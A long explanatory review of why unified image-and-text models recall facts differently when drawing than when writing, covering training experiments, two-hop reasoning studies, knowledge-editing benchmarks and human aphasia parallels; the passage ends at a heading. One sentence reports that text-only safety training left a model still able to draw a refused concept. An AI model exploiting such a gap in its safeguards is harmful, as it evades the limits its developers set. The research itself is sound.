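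To find out what helped GLM-Omni, the researchers trained it again on the same interleaved examples but removed the loss on the pictures in them. The model still received those pictures as input, and it still trained on the words around them and on its ordinary drawing tasks. Its average on the other half fell from 26.86% (47 correct answers) to 13.71% (24). Most of the drop was in colours, shapes and stripes.

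That is almost exactly where text-only alignment had left it. Evidently, seeing a picture between a question and its answer wasn't enough, and GLM-Omni had to be trained to produce the picture in response to the question. Perhaps this training taught it to bring visual details into its hidden states whenever a question came up, which would overcome gating. The result fits that explanation, but Li and colleagues didn't examine the hidden states to test it. The difference is too large to be due to the chance selection of questions, but without repeated runs, chance variation in training could still explain part of it.

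### Are correctly drawn facts easier to state?

Li and colleagues also checked whether the facts a model could state were the same ones it could draw. They compared the share of correct answers for facts the model had drawn correctly with the share for facts it had drawn wrongly. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and the 175 test facts.

| Model and alignment | Stated, of those drawn correctly | Stated, of those drawn wrongly | Difference in percentage points |
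|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, text-only | 11 of 46 | 16 of 129 | +11.5 |
| BAGEL, interleaved | 15 of 46 | 15 of 129 | +21.0 |
| GLM-Omni, text-only | 6 of 87 | 16 of 88 | −11.3 |
| GLM-Omni, interleaved | 25 of 80 | 22 of 95 | +8.1 |
| SenseNova-U1, text-only | 45 of 97 | 4 of 78 | +41.3 |
| SenseNova-U1, interleaved | 44 of 100 | 6 of 75 | +36.0 |

In five of the six cases, the model stated a larger share of the facts it drew correctly than of the facts it did not. This link between drawing and stating was by far the strongest in SenseNova-U1, but even that model stated fewer than half of the facts it could draw.

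This link may reflect differences between kinds of fact more than differences between individual facts. After interleaved alignment, 45 of SenseNova-U1's 50 correct answers were about badge shapes and countries. If the model still drew nearly all shapes and countries correctly, those facts alone would produce a strong link across the whole set. But within one kind, such as shapes, there would be almost no wrongly drawn facts for comparison. We therefore can't tell from these totals whether learning to draw a particular badge makes that badge easier to describe. Comparing facts within each kind that the model draws correctly about half the time would answer this.

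### Is modal aphasia a training artifact?

Aerni and colleagues argue that modal aphasia is a fundamental property of current unified models and "not just a training artifact". Their evidence is that it appears in Janus-Pro and Harmon, two models that were built and trained differently, and in ChatGPT-5, which they hadn't trained.

None of the controlled experiments trained the models to describe the new names in words. Both architectures lacked this training, so comparing them can't show whether the failures came from the missing training or from a structural limit. Even a model with no structural limit could have failed, because the loss didn't determine its written answers. The poster results are also ambiguous, because ChatGPT-5's training probably included few written descriptions of the posters.

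Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, added or changed facts through understanding tasks alone or generation tasks alone. They report that training on one kind of task often had little effect on the other. This is evidence that the pattern is more general, but each experiment again omitted training on the kind of task that failed to improve.

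Models don't always draw better than they describe, either. On Wang and colleagues' questions about world knowledge, BAGEL answered correctly 88% of the time in words and 59% of the time in pictures. We'd expect this if performance follows the training data, since there is plenty of text about famous people and places. It is weak evidence, though, because many of the questions include a picture, and writing someone's name is easier than drawing a recognisable face.

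The made-up words are stronger evidence for Aerni and colleagues' claim. Before they trained Janus-Pro on "pectatinul", the model could already connect the word "red" with red things in pictures. Chen and colleagues report a score of 0.90 on GenEval's colour prompts. If the model used a single representation of red for both drawing and writing, learning to draw red for "pectatinul" should also have made "red" a likely answer to questions about the word, without separate practice. The failure therefore reflects the network as well as its training data, since the network doesn't make this connection by itself.

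Better training data might still make the connection. SenseNova-U1's results on shapes and countries suggest that it can, at least for some facts, though Li and colleagues trained different models on different material. A more direct test would use the original 600 portraits, with written answers for 300 of the people. Each hair colour would appear with about 50 names in the text, which should be plenty for learning which word goes with which colour. If Janus-Pro then described the other 300 people about as accurately as it drew them, the missing signal would be enough to explain the original gap. If its answers stayed near 20% while its portraits remained accurate, a structural limit would be much more plausible.

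## Recalling a detail in one step or in many

Janus-Pro makes 576 predictions to draw Halsey Welson, but only one to pick a letter in a multiple-choice question about her hair. This difference could cause a gap in recall between the two tasks even if the same weights stored her hair colour for both. A weakly stored detail might build up over the many steps of a drawing. A written answer might also require the model to recall her appearance from her name, and then the word for that appearance, in a single pass through the network.

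### How a weak memory could add up

Suppose Halsey Welson's name makes blue hair only slightly more likely than black, by 55% to 45%. If the model samples one word with these odds, it is right 55% of the time. But a portrait contains many codes for hair, and the name can influence each of them.

Let $D$ be the number of blue hair codes so far minus the number of black ones. The odds for the next code might then be

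$$\log\frac{P(\text{blue})}{P(\text{black})} = a + cD.$$

Here $a = 0.2$ is the influence of the name, which gives the 55%, and $c$ is the influence of each earlier code. The table shows how often most of the hair turns out blue if the hair takes up 101 codes.

| Influence of earlier codes | Mostly blue, no guidance | Mostly blue, guidance weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None ($c = 0$) | 84% | Over 99% |
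| Weak ($c = 0.1$) | 74% | Over 99% |
| Strong ($c = 1$) | 58% | 85% |
| First code decides everything | 55% | 73% |

If the codes did not influence each other, the hair would be a speckled mix of blue and black. With a weak influence, the hair is nearly all one colour, and that colour is still right 74% of the time. If the first code determines all the others, drawing is no more reliable than answering.

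Guidance changes these odds a lot because it multiplies the difference between the scores with and without the prompt by 5. The earlier codes affect both sets of scores equally, so that difference is just $a$. Guidance therefore raises the influence of the name from 0.2 to 1 and leaves $cD$ unchanged.

Diffusion and rectified flow models update the whole image at each step, so they can accumulate weak influences without settling on a colour early. A slight shift toward blue in each of 25 steps could have a large effect on the final image.

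The written answers about the portraits limit how much of the gap this can explain. Suppose that a name raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 22%, which is about as much as Janus-Pro's scores allow. If each image code were an independent vote with the same odds, it would take more than 500 votes for the right value to win 60% of the time. That is most of the codes in the portrait, but hair or eyes fill only part of it. With a guidance weight of 5, about 20 votes would be enough. Aerni and colleagues used that weight in another experiment with Janus-Pro, so guidance may well have helped with the portraits too.

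This calculation assumes that the name influences image codes no more than it influences words. Its influence on image codes is probably much stronger, because the training rewarded only the right image codes. If so, the model relies less on adding up weak signals.

Guidance would also work on written answers. A researcher could score each option with the name and with the name blanked out, then multiply the difference by 5. If the 22% came from a small influence on every question, the score would rise to about 31%. The researcher could also check the first few hair codes of each portrait. If weak influences add up, these codes should have the wrong colour more often than the finished hair does.

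A model can also use the finished parts of a picture as cues for the rest. ChatGPT-5's posters matched the originals almost pixel for pixel apart from the faces, and a model that has memorised a poster this well could use each part to recall the next. But such cues can't explain the results on the abstract images, because that dataset contains every combination of shape, colour, pattern and position. Knowing that a shape is a triangle therefore doesn't help a model place it, yet Janus-Pro and Harmon still drew the held-out combinations accurately.

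### Two recalls in one pass

Researchers call a question that requires two facts in sequence a two-hop question. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. For Halsey Welson, the bridge would be a representation of her blue hair, and the second hop would go from that representation to the word "blue".

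Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose that Janus-Pro forms a representation of blue hair at layer 22 of 30, but the units that convert that representation into the word are in layer 14. Those units can't use it because layer 14 has already run. The portrait can still be right, because the image head reads the last layer. While the model is drawing, each finished code also goes back in at the first layer, so the lower layers can then process it.

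Biran and colleagues looked for this problem in six language models using 82,020 two-hop queries. They removed queries that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", since a correct answer might have come from a familiar association. They compared queries the model got right with queries it got wrong despite answering correctly when asked about each fact separately. To find the bridge, they inserted a hidden state from the query into a second prompt, which led the model to name and describe whatever the state represented.

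The table gives the average layers at which they first found the bridge at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and the final answer at the end of the query.

| Model | Layers | Bridge, query answered correctly | Bridge, query answered wrongly | Final answer, query answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
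| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The bridge appeared before the answer in every model, as we'd expect if the model takes the two steps in order. The evidence that failures come from a late bridge is weaker, because the bridge appeared up to three layers later in failed queries than in successful ones in four models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

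Copying a later hidden state back into an earlier layer corrected 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the token. A query counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, so these figures show what the earlier layers could do with the information. Using the same pair for every query would correct fewer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested layer order more directly by controlling where a model learned each fact. They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and trained four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They tested the models on the other 243.

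All four models learned the separate facts. They mostly answered the new two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance without it. If layer order were the only obstacle, about half the chains should have worked, because the first fact would be stored in an earlier layer than the second in about half of them. The researchers then trained the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12–24, but accuracy stayed near chance. This training also made the model worse at recalling the separate facts, but not enough to explain a complete failure.

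The right layer order therefore isn't enough. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns "Hay" separately as the output that completes the first fact and as the input that starts the second. A hidden state that makes the model write "Hay" may not work as the input for looking up where she was born.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism of this kind in an eight-layer transformer trained on symbolic facts and some two-hop combinations. The model learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had already served as a second hop in training, but stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only by itself. In both cases the lower layers retrieved the bridge. But during training on a fact by itself, the lower layers also retrieved the answer, so the upper layers only had to pass it on and never learned to look up that fact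 from a bridge.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the hidden states through the same layers twice, so that the layers that had learned to look up facts could also process the bridge. The model could then answer every type of two-hop question in their test.

Janus-Pro's training has a similar weakness. The model was trained to name colours from pictures, which enter the backbone at the first layer, but not to name a colour that its own layers had retrieved from a person's name.

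Models can answer some two-hop questions without an intermediate step, though. Balesni and colleagues also taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked for a fact about the language, such as who created it. The model got about 20% of these questions right, compared with 65% when the question named the language. It also answered some questions correctly when both facts were invented, if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

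The portraits resemble the half-invented case, because the model had to learn a new link from Halsey Welson to blue hair but already had the link from blue hair to the word "blue". If Janus-Pro had combined the two links for 10% of the facts and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 28%, clearly more than it did. The multiple-choice format should also have helped, because with "blue" among the options, the model only had to recognise that the word matched the hair colour.

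So the general difficulty of two-hop questions probably isn't the whole explanation. An important difference is that Llama had learned to write the name of the programming language, while Janus-Pro had learned only to draw the hair. An intermediate answer stored in a form suited to image codes may be harder to convert into a word, which would again suggest separate representations.

Two-hop questions can be hard even when both facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models received three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The transformers of that size did best, at about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of other text.

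### When the first hop starts from a picture

Models that answer questions about pictures face a two-hop problem whenever the picture doesn't contain the answer. Given a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in, a model has to recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared how well 14 models recalled such facts from a picture and from a name in text. They collected 1,000 questions for each model, using only pictures it had identified correctly. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures than with names.

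The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. If developers built a model by adding image input to an existing language model, its scores for names come from the original model.

| Model | From a name | From a picture | From a name, with written reasoning | From a picture, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
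| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

To find the layers at which a model recognises what is in a picture, the researchers trained linear probes on 50 kinds of object. In three LLaVA-style models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply only in the middle to late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had far more training on images, the probes did well at every layer. These results match the accuracy scores. Language models look up many facts in their early feed-forward layers, and the LLaVA-style models recognised the glacier only after those layers had run.

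Venhoff and colleagues also gave the original language model the name in text and copied its outputs from those early layers into the LLaVA-style models. This closed 35% of the accuracy gap on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. The result shows that the LLaVA-style models lacked these outputs, but it is weaker evidence about timing because the copied outputs may already contain part of the answer.

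Written reasoning helped most models more when they started from a picture than from text. When a model writes "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name passes through the network from the first layer, so the early feed-forward layers can use it. The gain also depends on how well a model reasons in writing. LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly worse with written reasoning, partly because its answers became less structured.

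The problem seems small in at least one more recent model. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of 500 questions about photographs. The model answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. It could name the subject itself for only 35% and 47% of the questions, so failures of recognition may explain the lower scores from photographs without any problem of timing. Most of the wrong answers involved facts that the model couldn't recall even when given the name.

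These studies show that a late first hop can harm recall and that more training on images can prevent it. But the first hop in verbal recall starts from a name in text, which language models process early. Layer order could explain the recall gap only if the look forms late even though the name is available from the start. None of these studies measured when the look forms in a unified model.

### Competition from language habits

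ChatGPT-5's description of the Harry Potter poster is more than 200 words long, so a lack of steps can't explain its errors. Each word depends on the words before it, which can reinforce a mistake as easily as a correctly recalled detail. After placing Dumbledore's face in the upper left, the model described him as looking down over the group.

The error probably began with the film's title. ChatGPT-5's training text presumably contains many plot summaries and cast lists for the film but few descriptions of its poster, so the title raises the score of "Dumbledore" whether or not he is on the poster.

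Such a habit can hide a real memory. Suppose the model is about to name the next character, and the only candidates are "Dobby" and "Dumbledore", with equal scores. If a visual memory of the poster adds 1 to the score of "Dobby", the model says "Dobby" 73% of the time. If the title also adds 2 to the score of "Dumbledore", that falls to 27%, although the memory is just as strong.

The description of the poster for *The Return of the King* has the same weakness. It names nine characters, from Aragorn to Gollum, and adds Minas Tirith and a cavalry battle. This would be a good summary of the film, but the grader found four invented details in it. Drawing the poster should be less prone to such errors, because the pictures that appear beside a film's title include the poster itself.

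Language habits can even override a picture in the input. Aerni and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision-language models failed to detect changes to popular images. A remembered picture presumably has even less influence on the answer.

Habits about a particular subject can't have caused the gap for the portraits, because the researchers paired the names with the faces at random. A general preference could still have hidden a weak memory. If Janus-Pro tended to answer "black" for everyone, a small increase in the score of "blue" after Halsey Welson's name might not change its answer. Guidance with the name blanked out would remove that preference. It wouldn't help with the posters, because the film's title brings up both the poster and the plot, and guidance would amplify both.

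### Drawing before answering

If a model can draw a detail and can read it from a picture, it should be able to answer a question by drawing the detail and then reading it from the drawing. Researchers call this a visual chain of thought. Li and colleagues tested it on the models that had received interleaved training, which includes examples of drawing a picture partway through an answer. They used the half of the invented facts for which the models had never seen a written answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with a drawing.

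| Fact | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font colour | 12 → 16 | 24 → 24 | 4 → 8 |
| Item count | 32 → 20 | 20 → 48 | 16 → 20 |
| Jersey number | 0 → 4 | 0 → 36 | 0 → 20 |
| Badge shape | 20 → 56 | 64 → 68 | 84 → 92 |
| Larger country | 56 → 48 | 40 → 48 | 96 → 96 |
| Flag stripes | 0 → 0 | 40 → 64 | 0 → 8 |
| Book title | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Average | 17.14 → 20.57 | 26.86 → 41.14 | 28.57 → 34.86 |

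The jersey numbers are the best evidence that drawing helps. GLM-Omni went from none correct to 9 out of 25, and SenseNova-U1 went from none to 5. Guessing would produce about one correct answer in four tests of this size. BAGEL's overall gain is only six questions out of 175, which could easily be chance.

A model can't reliably read off a detail that it has drawn wrongly, so its drawing accuracy roughly limits how much drawing first can help. When Li and colleagues asked for pictures of the same 175 things, GLM-Omni drew 80 correctly, and it stated the detail correctly for 72 when it drew first. The figures are 46 and 36 for BAGEL, and 100 and 61 for SenseNova-U1. Drawing first nearly closed the gap between drawing and stating for GLM-Omni but left much of it for SenseNova-U1. SenseNova-U1 may draw less accurately in the middle of an answer than from a full caption, or it may misread its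 own pictures, but Li and colleagues don't report which.

The score for book titles stayed at zero, even though SenseNova-U1 had drawn most of them correctly in the original test. Part of the reason may be that the spelling rule was more lenient for drawn titles, so a title drawn with one wrong letter could count as correct while an exact copy of it would fail.

The comparison is informative because the answers without a drawing also involved several steps of written reasoning. SenseNova-U1, for instance, described Dulmark's jersey in writing before giving the wrong number. When it drew the jersey first, it correctly read the number as 31. The extra written steps had added detail but had not made the answer correct.

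This also explains why written reasoning works better for the glacier than for the jersey. The glacier's name is a bridge that the model can write down. The bridge between Dulmark and 31 is what his jersey looks like, which the model has to draw if it can't describe it.

In September 2025, Aerni and colleagues tried a much simpler version with ChatGPT-5. They repeated the poster test but told the model to "first visualize" each poster before describing it. ChatGPT-5 couldn't generate images as part of its reasoning, but they hoped the instruction might still put the model into the state it uses for drawing. The descriptions again contained far more errors than the images, and only the descriptions contained invented characters or objects.

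The two tests aren't directly comparable, because ChatGPT-5 had no special training for the task and Aerni and colleagues used the faster "Instant" version of GPT-5 instead of the one in their main experiment. But the failure suggests that asking a model to imagine a picture isn't enough to make the visual details available in words, or to overcome gating if that is what causes the gap.

When drawing first does help, several explanations fit the gain equally well. Weak memories may add up over the many steps that drawing provides. The model may recall an object's appearance in layers too late to convert it into a word, in which case the finished picture feeds that appearance back in at the first layer. Or language habits may favor a wrong number, and the picture outweighs them by putting the correct number in the input.

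Separate storage predicts the same gain. In BAGEL, the generation expert could hold the only copy of a jersey number, and the understanding expert could read it from the finished picture. Editing the picture before the model answers wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. If a researcher changed the 31 on Dulmark's jersey to 54 and the model then answered "54", this would show only that it was reading the picture, which all of them predict.

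## Text edits that do not reach images

The recall gap can also occur in the other direction, where a model writes that apples are blue but still draws them red. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in three models by knowledge editing, which replaces a fact by changing a model's weights directly instead of training it on new examples. The edits often changed what a model wrote, but at best only 18.5% of its images showed the new facts.

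Some models, then, can draw things they can't describe, while others don't draw things even though they can describe them. Psychologists have often taken a two-way pattern like this as evidence of separate systems in the brain. Whether the same inference is valid for these models depends on what the edits changed and how the researchers scored them.

### How to edit a fact

Editing methods mostly target the feed-forward layers, where each unit adds a fixed vector $w_r$ when the incoming vector matches its vector $u_r$. Let $k$ list how strongly each unit responds at the word "apple" in "The colour of the apple is", and let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors $w_r$. The layer's output is $Wk$. The editing algorithm changes $W$ and keeps the vectors $u_r$ fixed.

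It first searches for a vector $c$ that makes "blue" the most likely next word when added to the layer's output. In the simplest case, it then changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = \frac{c\,k^{\top}}{k \cdot k + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that limits the size of the change. Whenever $k$ comes up again, the layer adds almost exactly $c$. If a different prompt produces $k'$ instead, the layer adds

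$$\Delta W\,k' = \frac{k \cdot k'}{k \cdot k + \lambda}\; c.$$

If $k'$ is as long as $k$ but points 60° away from it, the edit adds only about half of $c$. An edit can therefore work on the original sentence and fail on a similar one.

Gao and colleagues used three algorithms, MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, which spread each edit over several layers (five in these experiments) and are designed to protect the model's other knowledge. AlphaEdit does this by limiting its changes to directions that ordinary prompts hardly use. The researchers had to relax this limit in two of the models, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2, because their backbones also prepare the input for image generation and may leave too few directions free.

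### Facts that the models state but don't draw

The benchmark, UniKE, contains 2,971 edits: 964 change an object's colour, material, shape, size or pattern, and 2,007 change a relation, such as a person's occupation or the place where something is. The image prompts mention neither the old value nor the new one. For example, to test an edit that makes bananas green, the researchers ask the model for a picture of a banana and have a vision-language model check its colour. A written answer passes if its first token is correct. The researchers applied the edits one after another to the same copy of a model, so later edits could disturb earlier ones.

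They also had the edited model write reasoning about the object before drawing it. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded at each step.

| Model | Algorithm | Stated | Drawn | Stated in the reasoning | Drawn after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | MEMIT | 59.8 | 8.7 | 43.6 | 24.4 |
| Ovis-U1 | PMET | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| Ovis-U1 | AlphaEdit | 64.7 | 7.4 | 44.5 | 20.7 |
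| BLIP3o-4B | MEMIT | 68.9 | 15.2 | 45.5 | 16.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | PMET | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| BLIP3o-4B | AlphaEdit | 77.9 | 16.1 | 61.7 | 17.3 |
| OmniGen2 | MEMIT | 58.3 | 8.7 | 44.6 | 12.2 |
| OmniGen2 | PMET | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| OmniGen2 | AlphaEdit | 76.4 | 11.5 | 58.9 | 17.9 |

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues contrast text success of about 92% with image success of 18.5%, but the two figures come from different models and editing methods. OmniGen2 reached 92% text success on relation edits with AlphaEdit, and 13% of its images showed those edits. BLIP3o-4B reached 18.5% image success with PMET, and its text success was 76.3%. That still leaves a gap of about 58 percentage points between text and images.

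In reasoning first, the model puts the fact into words and then draws from them, which is the reverse of a visual chain of thought. This raised Ovis-U1's score by 18.6 points when the edits were made with PMET. In one example, the researchers had edited the model to change the pattern on a peacock's plumage to "floral". The edited model wrote about flowers, leaves and vines, then drew a peacock with flowers on its body. BLIP3o-4B gained only about one point, whichever algorithm was used.

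Even when a model has just written down the new fact, it often doesn't draw it. Ovis-U1 showed the new facts in its images about half as often as it stated them in its reasoning, and the other two models did so about a third as often. A model with the fact in its input doesn't need to remember it, so these failures must have another cause. Some of the facts are hard to draw. Shapes had the lowest scores among the attributes. Pictures rarely show who created something, and the models also did poorly on edits about creators, although they learned them well in text. They did better on occupations, which a uniform or a tool can indicate.

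Gao and colleagues don't report how often the original models' images happened to match the new facts, so we can't tell how much of the 18.5% image score came from the edits. They also don't report how often the models succeeded when the prompt simply asked for a blue apple or a cube-shaped watermelon, so we don't know how close to 100% a perfect edit could come.

### How much of the gap is brittle editing?

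The text test used the same sentence that the algorithm had used to make the edit. Gao and colleagues also tested the attribute edits with sentences about a realistic scene, a complicated scene with several objects, and a product derived from the object, such as tomato sauce. Text success was roughly 70% lower on average for the realistic scenes than for the original sentences. (The true drop may be slightly smaller, because the researchers appear to have divided both scores by 959, the number of original sentences, although there were only 874 realistic scenes.) The change in wording could be very small. The new peacock sentence, for example, replaced "plumage" with "feathers" and added "in its natural habitat".

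An image prompt is at least as far from the original sentence, because it doesn't mention the attribute at all. A fairer comparison would be between the images and text success on unfamiliar wording. With the original sentences, the models stated 34–55% of the new attributes, depending on the model and algorithm. A 70% drop would leave 10–17%, not far above the 6–13% of images that showed the change. Brittle editing might therefore account for most of the gap for attributes.

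The written reasoning suggests the opposite, since it included 28–45% of the new attributes, and this share fell by only about a tenth in realistic scenes. So the edited fact was often still available in text if the prompt specifically led the model to recall it, which a plain request for a picture of an apple doesn't do. This looks like the gating problem in reverse, with the fact stored in the weights but inactive when the model draws.

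### What reaches the image generator

All three models process the prompt with a language model and generate the image with a separate diffusion transformer. Ovis-U1 joins the hidden states from the last two layers of its language model into vectors of 4,096 numbers, then uses a fixed matrix to reduce these to the 1,536 numbers it passes to the diffusion transformer. OmniGen2 passes on its final hidden states unchanged. BLIP3o-4B adds 64 learned tokens to the prompt and passes on only the hidden states of those tokens.

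Gao and colleagues measured how much of an edit gets this far, using 100 edits made with PMET. They ran the same neutral image prompt through the original model and the edited one. If $C$ and $C'$ are the vectors that the two language models produce, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert C' - C \rVert}{\lVert C \rVert}.$$

They also averaged the vectors that reached the diffusion transformer in the original and edited models, and calculated $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two averages. This shift is 0 if the averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

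| Model | Relative change | Shift without reasoning | Shift with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 8% | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| BLIP3o-4B | 53% | 0.031 | 0.064 |
| OmniGen2 | 26% | 0.018 | 0.092 |

The edits changed BLIP3o-4B's vectors almost seven times as much as Ovis-U1's, but BLIP3o-4B's images showed the new facts only about twice as often. The change also has to lead the diffusion transformer to draw blue, and these measurements give only the size of the change, not its direction.

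Gao and colleagues describe the fixed matrix in Ovis-U1 as a bottleneck. It preserves directions that account for about 35% of an edit's squared length, close to the 37.5% we'd expect for a random direction. But the matrix can't have caused the small relative change of 8%, because they measured it before the matrix. They give almost the same figure, 7.7%, for the input to the diffusion transformer, though perhaps for a different editing algorithm. The matrix therefore seems to shrink the rest of the signal about as much as the edit. The size of the change stayed nearly constant across the diffusion transformer's blocks.

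Written reasoning increased the shift by a factor of 8.6 in Ovis-U1, 5.1 in OmniGen2 and 2.1 in BLIP3o-4B. Ovis-U1 also gained the most in image accuracy. But any extra text, even text about red apples, would move the average. Comparing these shifts with those from the original model's reasoning would show how much the new fact contributed.

This result is quite different from the one for Janus-Pro's portraits, where all the new knowledge was in the backbone. The UniKE models have a diffusion transformer with its own weights, which has presumably learned from many pictures of red apples. It could go on drawing them red even after an edit changes their colour in the language model. The result fits the explanation based on separate weights, but it can't show whether a shared backbone keeps visual and verbal knowledge apart.

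The training-signal explanation also fits, because the search for $c$ checks only whether the model will write "blue" and doesn't reward a change that would also make it produce an image of a blue apple. Aerni and colleagues found a related problem with safety training, in which a model that had learned in text to refuse requests for a concept could still draw it.

### A human parallel

Aerni and colleagues compare modal aphasia to optic aphasia, a rare disorder in which people recognise objects by sight but can't name them, though they can name the same objects by touch or from a description. In the classic account, *Optic Aphasia* (1982), Beauvois located the problem between a visual and a verbal system of meaning, each of which works normally. *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* cites an argument that takes optic aphasia and the similar tactile aphasia as evidence for separate verbal,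 visual and tactile systems.

*Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* (Veronelli, Bonandrini and colleagues, 2024) describes an 81-year-old woman who had had a stroke. She named 12 of 25 everyday objects by sight, 22 of the same 25 by touch, and 36 of 38 things from definitions. Many of her errors repeated an earlier answer. After correctly naming a pencil sharpener, she called a pair of tweezers a pencil sharpener and an old telephone token a "pencil sharpener of the past". The last answer suggests that she knew something about the token even though she couldn't name it. She could also draw objects from memory well enough for other people to recognise them.

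Her drawings are the closest parallel to the models. Her naming problem is different, because it arises when she sees an object and mostly disappears when she is given only a description. Janus-Pro can name the colours in an input picture, but it cannot name the colour of Halsey Welson's hair from her name alone.

The case for two systems of meaning isn't settled even for people. Hillis and Caramazza (1995), in *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual and Semantic Processing*, studied a patient, DHY, who showed the usual signs of optic aphasia and did well on standard tests of meaning that didn't require naming. DHY did far worse on versions of those tests that required more detailed knowledge. They concluded that patients like DHY may have a single system of meaning that they can reach only partially by sight, well enough to pass an easy test but not to find the exact name.

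Comparing a model's drawing with its writing can mislead if one test requires more than the other. In UniKE, a written answer needs only one correct token, while a picture must clearly show the new fact. The portrait tests in Aerni and colleagues' work are better matched, since drawing and writing both require the same choice among a few hair colours.

### Two opposite deficits in one network

If a patient can walk but not run, we can't conclude that walking and running depend on separate systems, because a damaged knee could spare the easier task. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use this example to explain why psychologists look for a second patient with the opposite deficit. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and a difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain both deficits.

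A double dissociation can still have a single cause. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that one process can produce either kind of dissociation. Suppose a model divides a fixed capacity between visual and verbal detail, so that giving more to visual detail improves drawing and harms describing. A model that strongly favors visual detail and one that strongly favors verbal detail would form a double dissociation, although they differ only in how much capacity they give to each.

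Dunn and Kirsner also object to the assumption that an experimental change can affect only one process. Nearly 3,000 successive edits to the same few layers probably affect more than one.

They propose looking instead for a reversed association, in which performance on two tasks rises together between some conditions but moves in opposite directions between others. A simple trade-off can't produce this pattern because it never improves both tasks at once, and neither can a single process that always helps both tasks.

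SenseNova-U1's results on the invented facts seem to have this pattern. After correction for guessing, it drew 12% of the item counts correctly and stated 9%. It did better at both with the larger countries, drawing 96% and stating 36%. With the jersey numbers, it drew 88% but stated none, so its drawing score was higher than for item counts and its stating score was lower. The drop from 9% to zero is too small to rely on, because the 9% comes from 16 correct answers out of 50, and guessing alone would do at least that well about one time in six. Jersey numbers and item counts also differ in how hard they are to state, so these aren't the same two tasks under different conditions.

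*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes a network that learned to pronounce written words by way of their meanings. After damage, some versions of the network did worse on abstract words and others did worse on concrete words, although no part of the network was specifically for either kind.

*Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, and depended less on the feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore harmed abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections harmed concrete words more.

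Damage to the same set of connections can also produce opposite impairments. Malharin and colleagues built a simpler network that linked the letters of 80 words directly to features of their meanings. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies had more trouble with abstract words, but some had more trouble with concrete ones. Damage to the recurrent connections affected concrete words more, which the researchers interpret as a partial division of labour that the network had learned.

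Chance variation can also produce apparent double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that two patients with opposite deficits may simply be the extremes of a bell curve. This problem is serious for studies of single patients but less serious for the model studies, because Aerni and colleagues found the gap across 600 portraits and three training runs per model, and Gao and colleagues found theirs with every combination of model and algorithm they tested.

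### Different models, different interventions

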